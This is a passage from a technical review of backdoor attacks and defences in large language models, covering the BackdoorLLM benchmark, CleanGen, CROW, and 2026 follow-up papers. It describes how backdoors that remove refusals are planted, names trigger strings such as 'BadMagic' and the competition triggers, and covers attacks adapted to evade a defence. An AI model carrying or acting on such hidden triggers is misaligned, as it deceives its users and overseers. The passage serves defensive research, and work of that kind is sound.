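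Quantisation stores weights in 4 bits, so each weight can take only 16 values. As a defence, it is meant to erase the attacker's small changes through rounding. There is little reason to expect this to remove the backdoor, because the attacker's changes all push the output in one direction, whereas rounding errors are roughly random and tend to cancel when the model adds up thousands of weighted inputs.

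Temperature affects only how the model picks its next token. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, the probability of choosing it at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature gives the model more chances to depart from the planted answer. A token that is 19 times as likely as its rival at $T=1$ is 361 times as likely at $T=0.5$ and only 2.7 times as likely at $T=3$. Li and colleagues searched temperatures from 0 to 3.0 and found that 3.0 worked best for targeted refusal and 0.5 for refusal removal. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't choose between these settings. Li and colleagues also chose the settings by their results, as does later work such as *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports whichever temperature gave the lowest attack success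 rate (ASR).

CROW is a special form of fine-tuning. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, observed that a clean model's hidden states change smoothly from one layer to the next, while a backdoored model's become unstable when the trigger appears. CROW therefore penalises abrupt changes. With $h_l$ as the hidden state after layer $l$ of $N$, the training loss is roughly

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\big(1-\cos(h_l,h_{l-1})\big)$$

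The defender doesn't know the trigger, so CROW imitates its effect. At each step, it slightly changes the numbers that represent the input words, in the direction that makes the layers least consistent, and then applies the penalty to the disturbed input. Training uses 100 clean examples, and Li and colleagues set $\alpha=11$ for both targets. With this setting, an average similarity of 0.9 between neighbouring layers adds 1.1 to the loss, a substantial part of a loss that typically lies between one and two.

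Yige Li and Jun Sun co-wrote both BackdoorLLM and CROW, one of the defences the benchmark tests.

### CleanGen's ratio test

CleanGen checks each word-piece as the model writes it. The method comes from Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, whose first author, Yuetai Li, is not the Yige Li who led the suite. It needs a second model, the reference model, which can be weaker than the first as long as the same attacker hasn't tampered with it. For each token $x_t$ that the suspect model proposes, CleanGen computes

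$$s_t=\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}{P^{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}$$

If $s_t$ is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with the reference model's choice, and the suspect model continues from there.

Suppose a user asks for a cake recipe and the prompt contains the trigger. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Proposed token | Suspect model | Reference model | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
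| "I" | 0.99 | 0.06 | 16.5 | Kept |
| "'m" | 0.99 | 0.30 | 3.3 | Kept |
| "sorry" | 0.98 | 0.002 | 490 | Replaced, perhaps by "happy" |

The first two tokens pass because many helpful answers also begin with "I'm". The third fails because a model without the backdoor would be unlikely to apologise when asked for a recipe. The answer can then continue normally, since "I'm happy" doesn't lead to a refusal.

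The threshold also limits what CleanGen can catch. A probability can't exceed 1, so the ratio can reach 20 only if the reference model gives the token a probability of 5% or less. Any token to which the reference model gives more than 5% will pass, however much the trigger raises its probability. CleanGen therefore protects against a planted answer only where the reference model would be unlikely to give the same answer.

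To save time, CleanGen has the suspect model write four tokens before the reference model checks them all in one run. If the second token fails, the third and fourth are discarded. Yuetai Li and colleagues found that CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens on ordinary prompts. If 5% of tokens were replaced independently, all four would pass about 81% of the time ($0.95^4$), so most of the work is kept. In their tests, each token took 1.19 to 1.5 times as long to write as without the defence.

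Yige Li and colleagues classify CleanGen as needing no defence data. The ratio test needs none, but the reference model does. Yuetai Li and colleagues made it by fine-tuning a base model on 1,800 ordinary conversations and 200 examples of harmless behaviour. Yige Li and colleagues used the recommended threshold of 20 and horizon of four tokens, but they don't name their reference model.

### Results for targeted refusal

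The table gives ASR with the trigger, in per cent, for the six defences other than the judge.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Quantisation | Pruning | Temperature 3.0 | CleanGen | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.50 | 70.11 | 97.92 | 22.00 | 21.47 | 0.13 | 11.65 |
| VPI | 98.99 | 11.20 | 95.42 | 29.50 | 21.20 | 0.03 | 2.56 |
| Sleeper | 54.91 | 8.50 | 43.17 | 3.50 | 9.57 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
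| MTBA | 89.90 | 62.50 | 93.16 | 32.50 | 18.32 | 0.11 | 5.88 |
| CTBA | 82.16 | 37.66 | 77.84 | 48.50 | 19.68 | 0.12 | 3.21 |
| **Average** | **84.09** | **37.99** | **81.50** | **27.20** | **18.05** | **0.09** | **4.66** |

Quantisation changed almost nothing, as one would expect if rounding errors cancel. CleanGen and CROW nearly removed the backdoor, and the other three reduced its effect by at least half.

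CleanGen's lead over CROW may come from a mistake in units. The suite has 200 test prompts, so the smallest possible rate above zero is 0.5%, but CleanGen's lowest score is 0.03%. Yuetai Li and colleagues report ASR as a fraction, so 0.02 in their paper means 2%. If someone copied the output of their code into a table of percentages, CleanGen's five scores are really 13%, 3%, 4%, 11% and 12%, averaging 8.6%, and CROW would be the better defence on this target. This isn't conclusive, because a few scores elsewhere in BackdoorLLM are also too small for 200 prompts, and CleanGen's scores for refusal removal are clearly percentages.

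The fine-tuning column varies most. It cut VPI from 98.99% to 11.20% but BadNets only from 94.50% to 70.11%, although the planted apology was the same. The triggers that faded, for VPI and Sleeper, are fixed phrases at the start of the instruction. The ones that lasted appear inside it and include "BadMagic", a word that none of the 100 clean examples is likely to contain. Wording and position can't be separated with these five attacks, but wording alone doesn't explain the MTBA result. MTBA's prompts carry one of the three strings at random. If fine-tuning had weakened the year phrase and "Discussing OpenAI" as much as it did in the single-trigger models, even a perfect "BadMagic" would have given

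$$\frac{100+11.20+8.50}{3}=39.9$$

and the measured score was 62.50%. With one training run per cell, some of this could also be chance.

The middle of the table calls for caution, because the CROW paper by Min and colleagues starts from the same undefended refusal rates but reports very different rates after fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation. It uses a different pruning method, which removes the smallest weights regardless of the inputs. That can explain the difference in the pruning results, but not in the other two. BackdoorLLM and the CROW paper, which share two authors, therefore disagree on whether fine-tuning removes a refusal backdoor.

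### The wrong baseline for refusal removal

For refusal removal without a defence, Yige Li and colleagues report an average of 96.14%, from individual scores of 100.00, 95.45, 98.81, 87.50 and 98.94. All five match, to the second decimal, the sentiment misclassification scores for the same model in the suite's main attack table. That table's refusal-removal column has different numbers, with an average of 84.24%. Somebody almost certainly copied the wrong column. The table below shows both baselines.

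| Attack | No defence, as printed | No defence, from the attack table | Fine-tuning | Quantisation | Pruning | Temperature 0.5 | CleanGen | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00 | 87.88 | 87.51 | 85.86 | 88.89 | 82.83 | 44.44 | 81.82 |
| VPI | 95.45 | 81.82 | 76.81 | 79.80 | 81.82 | 85.86 | 35.35 | 83.62 |
| Sleeper | 98.81 | 82.83 | 85.19 | 81.82 | 80.81 | 83.67 | 38.39 | 89.11 |
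| MTBA | 87.50 | 83.84 | 83.72 | 79.80 | 85.86 | 80.81 | 39.40 | 85.12 |
| CTBA | 98.94 | 84.85 | 85.86 | 87.88 | 90.91 | 84.69 | 53.54 | 88.44 |
| **Average** | **96.14** | **84.24** | **83.82** | **83.03** | **85.66** | **83.57** | **42.22** | **85.62** |

Two other details support this. The Llama-2 scores for refusal removal in the attack table are consistent with a test of 99 prompts, and so are many of the scores in this table, including all five pruning scores, which range from 80 out of 99 for Sleeper to 90 out of 99 for CTBA. Of the five printed baselines, only the 100.00% is consistent with 99 prompts.

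The text also suggests that the printed baseline is wrong. Yige Li and colleagues write that defences such as CROW and fine-tuning sometimes raised the ASR, but every defended score in the table is lower than the undefended score beside it. CROW's ASR does exceed the 84.24% baseline for four of the five attacks, and fine-tuning's exceeds it for two, so they evidently had the correct numbers when they wrote the discussion.

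The result depends on the baseline. With the printed baseline, every defence appears to help somewhat, with cuts of 10 to 13 points for all but CleanGen. With the other baseline, the averages for fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning, temperature and CROW are all within 1.5 points of the undefended average. No single score for these five changes by more than 6.3 points, which is less than the margin of error on 99 prompts, so they had no measurable effect. The suite's claim that defences can strengthen refusal removal is therefore no better supported than the printed table's suggestion that they weaken it.

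The 84.24% may not be the right baseline either. In their appendix, Yige Li and colleagues report higher rates for Sleeper (94.85%) and VPI (89.47%), probably on the same model. If they tested the defences on those versions, fine-tuning and pruning would have cut the rates by roughly 8 to 14 points on these two attacks. Measuring the undefended models again, on the same prompts and in the same run as the defended ones, would remove the doubt. The slides for their NeurIPS presentation, *Backdoors on LLMs*, repeat the conclusion that existing defences don't work against refusal removal, which holds for five of the six defences with any of these baselines.

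CleanGen is the exception, and it probably did better than its average of 42.22% suggests. Without the trigger, the five poisoned models already comply with about 34% of harmful requests. If CleanGen leaves that rate unchanged, it cut the trigger's effect from 50 percentage points to about 8. Most of the remaining answers scored as harmful would then be ones the model gives even without the trigger, or harmless answers scored incorrectly. Yige Li and colleagues report no ASR without the trigger for any defended model, so this can't be confirmed, though it would be simple to measure.

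### Fixed apologies and open-ended answers

Yige Li and colleagues give two reasons why defences work on targeted refusal but fail on refusal removal. A defence can learn to suppress one stock apology but not hundreds of different harmful answers, and fine-tuning may weaken a model's safety training, which helps the attacker.

CleanGen's own results cast doubt on the first reason. Yuetai Li and colleagues tested it against Chat Backdoor, an attack that makes a model give harmful answers to harmful requests. CleanGen cut the ASR from 77% to 3% on the version for single questions and from 65% to 2% on the version for longer conversations. Those answers were as open-ended as BackdoorLLM's. The ratio test can work without a fixed output because it only needs a token that is unlikely under the reference model, and the start of a harmful answer is unlikely under any reference model that would refuse.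 CleanGen may have done worse in BackdoorLLM because the reference model itself often complied. A token such as "This", at the start of "This guide will", would then have a probability above 5% in both models and pass the test.

Differences in the training data better explain the results for fine-tuning and CROW. The 100 clean Alpaca examples show the model how to answer harmless requests helpfully instead of giving the planted apology. But a set of ordinary instructions contains few or no refusals of harmful requests, so the training did little or nothing to push the model back towards refusing them. A defender could test this explanation by training on harmful requests paired with refusals, as the fine-tuning baseline in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) does.

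For pruning and temperature, the way of counting successes may matter more. A targeted refusal attack counts as successful if the response contains an apology, so garbling the model's answers lowers the ASR. If the suite scored refusal removal by looking for the absence of stock refusal phrases, as it seems to have done in its tests of TA², garbled answers would count as successes for the attacker. Under these rules, a model that produced random words would have an ASR of 0% on targeted refusal and 100% on refusal removal. Pruning shows a milder form of this pattern, with ASRs of 27.20% and 85.66% respectively. The best temperatures fit it too, since a high temperature breaks up apologies and a low one keeps the answers coherent enough to contain a refusal.

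The corrected baseline removes most of the evidence for the second reason, that fine-tuning weakened the models' safety training. The average ASR was 84.24% before fine-tuning and 83.82% after it. Any such effect should appear most clearly on harmful requests without the trigger, but the poisoned models still refuse two thirds of those.

### What perplexity can't register

Yige Li and colleagues report a perplexity beside every ASR to show how much each defence reduced quality. The average for the undefended refusal models is 7.66. Setting the temperature to 3.0 leaves that average, and the value for each of the five attacks, unchanged to two decimal places.

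That can't be a measure of the answers. Take a simplified case in which the model gives its preferred next token a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other 31,999 tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary. At $T=3$, the preferred token's advantage over each of the others shrinks from about 3.2 million to its cube root, which is 147, and its probability becomes

$$\frac{147}{147+31{,}999}\approx 0.5\%$$

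A real model spreads the remainder less evenly, so the damage is smaller. But text sampled at this temperature is still far more erratic than normal text and would have much higher perplexity.

The likely explanation is that Yige Li and colleagues computed perplexity by running each model over a fixed text, which is also the procedure in the Hugging Face guide they link to. Perplexity then depends only on the weights. Temperature and CleanGen leave the weights alone, so their perplexity has to stay the same no matter how bad the answers become. When Yige Li and colleagues credit CleanGen with cutting refusals "without any increase in perplexity", they report something that could not have come out otherwise. (For refusal removal, CleanGen's perplexity differs from the undefended value by 0.01 to 0.03 for three attacks, which this account doesn't explain.)

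Perplexity is a meaningful measure for defences that change the model's weights. Pruning raised the average from 7.66 to 11.93. Because perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, the pruned model gave each token on average about 36% less probability than before. CROW's average stayed at 7.66, so its extra training did not damage the model's general ability to predict ordinary text. Even for these defences, perplexity doesn't measure whether the model still follows instructions.

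Yuetai Li and colleagues measured answer quality with MT-bench, a set of varied questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. Their pruning baseline, which also used Wanda, looked fairly strong on three of their five attacks when judged by ASR alone. But it cut the models' MT-bench scores from between 5.02 and 6.31 to between 2.20 and 3.76, so the pruned models had lost much of their usefulness. CleanGen lowered them by at most 0.04 points. Li and colleagues didn't test a high temperature, and BackdoorLLM's table doesn't show what the roughly 66% of triggered prompts that no longer got an apology at $T=3.0$ got instead. The suite's code includes a GPT-4 quality rating that could have filled this gap, but the defence table doesn't include it.

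## Mid-2025 to 2026: later defences and attacks tested on the same ground

In BackdoorLLM's defence tests, CleanGen, which checks each token against a second model, did best on refusal removal and was among the best on targeted refusal. CROW, which fine-tunes a model so that its layers change smoothly, nearly eliminated targeted refusal but had no effect on refusal removal. Four papers from 2026 tested these defences, or new ones, on other models, targets and triggers. CleanGen was still among the best defences in the two papers that used it, though neither tested refusal removal. CROW failed on refusal removal in both papers that tested it there, and it also failed against the strongest attack on a model's tone.

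### Slanted answers about three topics

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of the four papers to a new benchmark suite. It reports more than 1,000 evaluations, mostly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, covering five attacks, three topics, four poisoning rates and two defences. The attacker in this study is the model's builder, who wants it to speak well or badly of abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. This attacker doesn't need to hide the poisoned data, so the poisoning rates range from 5% to 100% of the training data.

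Three of the attacks use the topic as the trigger. Virtual prompt injection (VPI), here in its original form, trains the model on slanted answers written by GPT-4. The other two topic-triggered attacks use only text from Llama-2, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with direct preference optimization (DPO). The remaining attacks, the composite attack CBA and EmbedX, add trigger words to the prompt. EmbedX first learns a vector that sets off the planted behaviour, then moves the vectors of real words towards it.

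The scores measure how negative the answers are, not attack success rates (ASRs). GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and Das and colleagues divided the result by ten. The untouched model scored 0.13. The test prompts came from the sets released with VPI. The table averages results over the three topics and four poisoning rates for attacks that aimed at negative answers. Its last column is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which the untouched model scored 0.46.

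| Attack | No defence | CROW | CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| DPO | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| CBA | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

CleanGen reduced the effect of every attack to the level of the untouched model. CROW reached that level only for the supervised attack and came close for CBA and DPO. It didn't help against VPI, and it made some VPI models worse. When the whole training set was poisoned, the score for OpenAI rose from 0.49 to 0.58 after CROW. When the attacker also appended each slanted answer to a normal one, the score for Biden rose from 0.45 to 0.67.

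The topic trigger alone doesn't explain CROW's weak result, even though CROW looks for the disruption that an odd string causes in a model's layers and a question about OpenAI contains no odd string. The supervised attack used the same trigger and, with fully poisoned data, reached 0.58 on OpenAI, higher than VPI, yet CROW cut it to 0.10. The two attacks differ in who wrote the answers and in the training recipe, and the experiments don't separate the effects of these differences.

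CROW also greatly reduced the model's knowledge, as measured by MMLU. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing earns 0.25 and the untouched model's 0.46 is 21 points above chance. After CROW, the models from the supervised attack were 7 points above chance and the DPO models were 4 points above. BackdoorLLM reported no change in perplexity after CROW, so either perplexity did not detect this kind of damage or CROW did more harm in these runs. Greater harm in these runs is quite possible, because the other two papers that tested CROW found only small losses on their own quality measures.

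CleanGen left MMLU scores between 0.44 and 0.48, which agrees with the method's original tests, where answer quality barely fell. The printed averages of 0.24 and 0.25 for two of the attacks contradict the individual scores above them and must be errors. Das and colleagues object that CleanGen doubles the computing overhead, because two models have to be held in memory. Memory use does double, but in the original tests generating an answer took at most 50% longer.

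The test favoured CleanGen because the reference model was the same Llama-2-7B-Chat that the attacks started from. A defence that replaces suspicious tokens with that model's choices will tend towards that model's score. A defender who downloads a fine-tuned model and has its clean original is well placed, but many won't know which model was the original.

Two gaps in the scoring affect the results for attacks as much as those for defences. The judge was given only the answer and told to look for negativity in general, so an answer that scolded Biden's critics would also count as a success. The paper also didn't measure the tone of answers on unrelated subjects, so a model trained only on hostile answers about OpenAI might have become hostile about everything and still appear to be successfully backdoored.

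Attacks meant to make answers more positive barely worked, because the untouched model was already positive. The lowest average negativity they reached for any topic and poisoning rate was 0.10, against 0.13 for the untouched model. Defending against these attacks could make answers more negative, as in one DPO run on abortion where CROW raised negativity from 0.15 to 0.36.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

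The method in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* starts from a measurement. Iwahana and colleagues planted two refusal-removal backdoors in one model and recorded how each trigger changed the model's activations. For a trigger $t$ and layer $l$, they averaged the change over a set $D$ of 50 prompts:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_l(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(h_l(x\oplus t)-h_l(x)\big)$$

Here $h_l$ is the activation at the last token, and TAC stands for trigger-activated change. From the middle layers onwards, two triggers of the same kind shifted the activations in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different kinds, such as the word "BadMagic" and a Shakespearean style, reached 0.6 to 0.8. If backdoors with the same goal share internal mechanisms, damaging one should damage the other.

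The defender therefore plants a backdoor on purpose. In the version for a downloaded model, the defender first fine-tunes it on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and 200 harmful requests without it, paired with refusals. The model now has the attacker's unknown backdoor and the defender's known one. The defender then fine-tunes it again on 200 requests with "BadMagic", this time paired with refusals. This teaches the model to ignore the known trigger, in the hope that the unknown one stops working too. Both steps use LoRA and together took under nine minutes on one GPU.

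Iwahana and colleagues built their tests on BackdoorLLM's code. They count 99 harmful requests in the suite's test, which is consistent with its scores, although BackdoorLLM's text gives the number as 120. They also say that they detect refusals by matching keywords, as the suite does. The table gives ASRs with the trigger, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Fixed syntax |
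|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84 | 92.93 | 77.78 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.58 | 87.88 | 24.24 |
| Pruning | 74.75 | 91.92 | 70.71 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 82.83 | 87.88 | 68.69 |
| CROW | 75.76 | 90.91 | 76.77 |
| BEEAR | 8.08 | 58.59 | 16.16 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.01 | 7.07 | 2.02 |

After repair with the dummy backdoor, between one and seven of 99 attack attempts still succeeded. The method worked as well on Qwen2.5-7B, where it cut attack success rates from between 75% and 88% to between 1% and 3%, and on Mistral-7B, where it left no rate above about 1%. Without a trigger, the repaired models complied with at most 2% of harmful requests. Llama's answers to ordinary questions scored slightly higher after the repair, but Mistral's score fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10.

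BackdoorLLM had tested fine-tuning only on ordinary instructions, so fine-tuning on refusals was the natural next test. Adding refusals helped against the syntax trigger, less against the random string, and hardly at all against the style trigger. This is probably because the poisoned model already refused about 95% of harmful requests without a trigger, so training it to refuse them taught it little. The dummy backdoor makes the model misbehave on a trigger the defender can reproduce, which gives the training an error to correct.

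BEEAR, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2024 for this kind of safety backdoor, has a similar aim but looks for the error inside the model. It repeatedly searches for a disturbance to one middle layer that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure", then trains the weights until the model answers safely despite the disturbance. In this test it was the strongest of the older defences on all three triggers, but it left the style backdoor working on 58.59% of requests and cut the random-string model's quality score from 5.30 to 1.59. Iwahana and colleagues used the official code with fixed settings, including layer 10 for the disturbance. The collapse on one model and the mild losses on the other two, which scored 4.74 and 4.56, suggest those settings need adjusting to each case, which a defender can't do without knowing the trigger.

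The pruning test in the table is weaker than BackdoorLLM's. It removed half of the LoRA weights, or about 0.15% of all the model's parameters, whereas BackdoorLLM removed half of all the weights.

Some of these ASRs may not come from a backdoor. In an experiment with a Bible-style dummy trigger, models that had learned only the random string or the syntax trigger complied with 72% to 86% of harmful requests in Bible style before the dummy trigger was planted, compared with 3% to 23% of plain requests. Either the archaic wording gets past safety training by itself, or the small GPT-2 model that rewrites the requests garbles them. The paper has no model without a backdoor as a control for the Shakespearean triggers, so the 92.93% in the table may be largely due to style alone. An unfamiliar word had a similar but smaller effect. Llama and Qwen models trained on the random string complied with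 about a third of the requests containing "BadMagic", which they had never seen.

The method's main weakness is that the defender has to know the attacker's goal. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the real one removed refusals, the real one survived with ASRs of 61.62% on Llama, 48.48% on Qwen and 83.84% on Mistral. Defenders could plant one dummy for each goal they fear, but the possible goals are unlimited. When the goals did match, the method also worked on backdoors that did something other than remove refusals. It reduced how often Mistral produced a planted "You are stupid" from 100% to 1.5% of 200 prompts. On GSM8K maths problems, it raised Llama's accuracy with the trigger present from 2% to 70.5%.

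The same researchers also acted as both attacker and defender in these experiments. Both backdoors came from the same LoRA recipe, with 200 examples each and similar harmful answers, which would favour shared internal mechanisms. To check that similar answers alone did not explain the resemblance, Iwahana and colleagues compared the backdoors with an optimized suffix that jailbreaks a model without any backdoor. On 16 prompts where all three methods produced near-identical answers, the two backdoors still resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix. They report single runs and no test against an attacker who trains a backdoor to look different inside the model.

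### Steering a suspect adapter back towards refusal

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where someone trusts a base model but has downloaded a LoRA adapter for it from a stranger. An adapter is the set of small matrices that LoRA trains, and people share it as a separate file. Yige Li, who led BackdoorLLM and co-wrote CROW, also co-wrote this paper, so it is not an independent check on either.

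The defence uses the same kind of vector as the hidden-state attack TA², but for the opposite purpose. To find the model's refusal direction at each of the last eight layers, it subtracts the average activation over harmless prompts from the average over harmful ones. The defender does this for the base model alone and again with the adapter. The two directions were much further apart for five backdoored adapters than for a clean one, so comparing them can warn of a backdoor without the trigger.

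The repair adds a fixed push to the activations while the model runs:

$$h_l'=h_l+1.1\,b_l+0.6\,\hat o_l$$

Here $b_l$ is the base model's refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The vector $\hat o_l$ is the part of the adapted model's direction that is perpendicular to $b_l$, also scaled to length 1. The combined push points about 29 degrees away from $b_l$, towards the adapted model's direction. No weights change, and computing the vectors took 15 seconds.

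Huo and colleagues trained adapters on GSM8K with 5% poisoned data. Their backdoors aimed to remove refusals, and they used BackdoorLLM's five attacks with the exact trigger strings. They probably used the suite's test requests as well, since nearly all their scores correspond to whole numbers out of 99. The table gives the average ASR (%) across the five attacks with the trigger present.

| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning | CROW | LoRA-Patch |
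|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 76.77 | 78.38 | 80.20 | 74.55 | 38.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.74 | 72.73 | 74.95 | 71.72 | 40.20 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 78.18 | 78.59 | 75.76 | 78.59 | 50.11 |

CROW changed none of the three averages by more than about two points. In BackdoorLLM it had moved the Llama-2-7B average by 1.4 points in the wrong direction, and in the dummy-backdoor tests it lowered the average over three triggers by 3.7 points. The weight of its smoothness penalty ranged from 5.5 to 11 across these papers. CROW thus had almost no effect on refusal removal in three groups of experiments on four base models, though two of the three groups come from a co-author of CROW.

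LoRA-Patch roughly halved the ASR on the Llama models and did less on Mistral. It is hard to tell how much of the backdoor remains, because the paper gives no ASR without the trigger. BackdoorLLM found that an unmodified Llama-3-8B complied with 34% of harmful requests. If that rate held here, the remaining ASR of 38.97% would mean that the patch had removed almost all of the trigger's effect. But Iwahana and colleagues' poisoned Llama-3.1 models complied with only 2% to 5% of requests without the trigger, and with a baseline that low, about half of the effect would remain.

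The defence's success also depended on the adapter's ordinary task. With adapters trained on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it cut average ASR from 73.54% to 42.02% on Llama-3-8B but only from 78.59% to 71.12% on Mistral. The choice of harmless prompts for computing the directions mattered more than the paper's main table suggests. The default was GSM8K questions, matching the maths adapter's task, but general Alpaca instructions worked better on Llama-3-8B, lowering average ASR to 22.8% rather than 38.97% with no loss of maths accuracy.

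Counting keywords can give a misleading ASR when steering breaks the model. When Huo and colleagues steered the first eight layers instead of the last eight, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 0% and the ASR rose to 100%. When they steered the next eight, accuracy and the ASR were both 0%. In both cases the model had stopped working, and the ASR depended on whether its output happened to contain a refusal phrase, not on whether the backdoor had been strengthened or removed.

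A constant push towards refusal affects every prompt, so it could make a model decline harmless requests. Maths accuracy stayed within two points on clean adapters, but maths problems are unlikely to trigger refusals. Harmless questions about medicines or locks would be a harder test.

Attackers can also adapt. Huo and colleagues trained new backdoors on Llama-3-8B with an added penalty for moving the refusal direction away from the base model's. The patch had cut the average success rate of ordinary backdoors from 79.0% to 35.4%, but it cut that of the new ones only from 79.2% to 62.2%. The penalty did not reduce the model's maths accuracy.

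### A trigger made of tone

In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Ziyu Liu (not the Liu who led ELBA-Bench), Li and colleagues (2026) use an emotional style as the trigger instead of a fixed string. They have a language model rewrite ordinary instructions in a style such as angry and urgent or cold and detached. In one example, a request to correct a sentence becomes a run of capitals, swearing and exclamation marks. The attacker supplies 1% of someone else's training data, or 364 examples for the Alpaca instructions, and pairs them all with the same planted response.

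On 2,000 test instructions, the attack success rate was between 99.30% and 99.75% on Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In a smaller test of 500, neutral instructions never set off the backdoor. But adding emoji, capitals and repeated punctuation to neutral instructions set it off 45% of the time on average, so lively or frustrated users would trigger it by accident.

Ziyu Liu and colleagues also ran BackdoorLLM's Sleeper and VPI strings as baselines, and the attacks ranked differently than they had in BackdoorLLM. "Current year: 2024", BackdoorLLM's weakest trigger on steering and usually on refusal, had an ASR of at least 98.60% on all four models. BadNets, among the strongest attacks in BackdoorLLM, had an ASR of 1% or less, though its trigger was "mn" instead of "BadMagic". The poisoning rate was 1%, far lower than in BackdoorLLM, and the planted response was also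 different. These differences make it impossible to isolate the cause, but BackdoorLLM's ranking of triggers evidently doesn't hold when an attacker controls only a small share of the data.

Clean fine-tuning also gave different results. In BackdoorLLM, three passes over 100 clean examples removed most of the VPI and Sleeper refusal backdoors. Ziyu Liu and colleagues ran four passes over the Alpaca examples not used in the attack or the test, which must be more than 10,000. On Llama-2-7B, VPI fell only from 99.05% to 61.35% and Sleeper from 99.15% to 80.85%, while the emotional trigger was still at 94.10%. Fine-tuning on far more clean data thus removed far less of the backdoors, so a defender can't use either result to judge how much clean data is enough.

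ONION, an older defence that deletes words that look improbable in their context, cut CBA's success rate from 89.95% to 11.67% on Llama-2-7B but left the emotional trigger's at 99.45%, because an angry sentence has no single odd word to delete. CleanGen was the exception among the defences, as it had been in BackdoorLLM. It checks the model's output rather than the user's input, so the form of the trigger makes no difference, but it needs a clean reference model suited to the same task.

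### Inherited models, triggers and prompts

Some of the defence papers have moved from Llama-2-7B-Chat to newer models. Das and colleagues still rely on it, though they repeated two of their five attacks on the 13B version, and Ziyu Liu and colleagues ran most of their defence tests on Llama-2-7B. The dummy backdoor and LoRA-Patch use Llama-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, which date from 2023 and 2024. The largest model used to test a defence in any of the four papers is Qwen2.5-32B, on which the dummy backdoor cut the ASR for a random-string trigger from 72.73% to zero. That result is encouraging for defending larger models, at least up to 32 billion parameters.

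The triggers have changed less. All five attacks against LoRA-Patch use the suite's three strings, alone or combined. Huo and colleagues also keep the suite's descriptions, writing that their VPI backdoor responds to a topic and that the composite attack fires only when all three strings are present. But they build both triggers as the suite does and mention no training examples containing only part of the composite trigger, so nothing in the data would teach a model either rule.

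This limits what CROW's good result in the suite shows. CROW nearly erased the suite's VPI backdoor but left the original VPI as strong as before. The targets differ (an apology in the suite's version, a hostile tone in the original), so the trigger isn't the only possible explanation. Still, success against the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" is no evidence that CROW protects against a model that slants its answers about OpenAI.

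The 99 harmful requests are also a weakness. They are public, three groups have now used them, and Huo and colleagues chose their steering strengths by looking at the ASR for BadNets on Llama-3-8B, which at 22.22% is the lowest in their main table. With 99 prompts, the margin of error at that level is about eight points, so small differences between defences mean little. Larger differences, such as the gap between the dummy backdoor and CROW, would hold on any reasonable test set, provided that counting refusal phrases is a fair way to score the defences.

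## Published backdoored models, 2024 to 2026

All four teams that tested defences in 2026 trained the backdoored models themselves. This takes computing time and makes their results hard to compare, because one recipe can produce backdoors of different strengths. For example, BackdoorLLM reports two refusal-removal scores for the Sleeper attack that are 12 points apart, probably on the same model. The same defence could therefore look useless against one version and effective against the other. Teams that download the same checkpoint avoid this problem.

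### Why detectors need clean models

A few backdoored models are enough to test a defence that tries to remove a backdoor. A detector, which takes an unfamiliar model and decides whether it contains a backdoor, needs many more, and some of them must be clean. If a detector raises no false alarm on $n$ clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

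which is 39% for 6 clean models and 4% for 68. Even a low rate matters when backdoors are rare. If one adapter in a thousand on a public site had a backdoor, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 50 clean adapters along with the bad one.

The clean models also need to resemble the poisoned ones. If a collection contains only backdoored fine-tunes and a researcher uses the original base model as the clean example, a detector can get a perfect score just by recognizing fine-tuning. A fair control is a copy trained on clean data, like those in PoisonBench.

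### The 2024 trigger-finding competition

Rando and Tramèr released some of their poisoned models with their 2023 attack on human feedback. Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) used the same attack on five copies of Llama-2-7B, each with its own secret trigger, for a contest at a 2024 conference on secure machine learning. They poisoned 25% of 42,000 training conversations, five times the share that Rando and Tramèr had found sufficient, to ensure every backdoor was strong. The triggers were "CalatheaOrnata", "SpyL4bb", "ILoveAppleJuice", "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" and a string of digits and punctuation.

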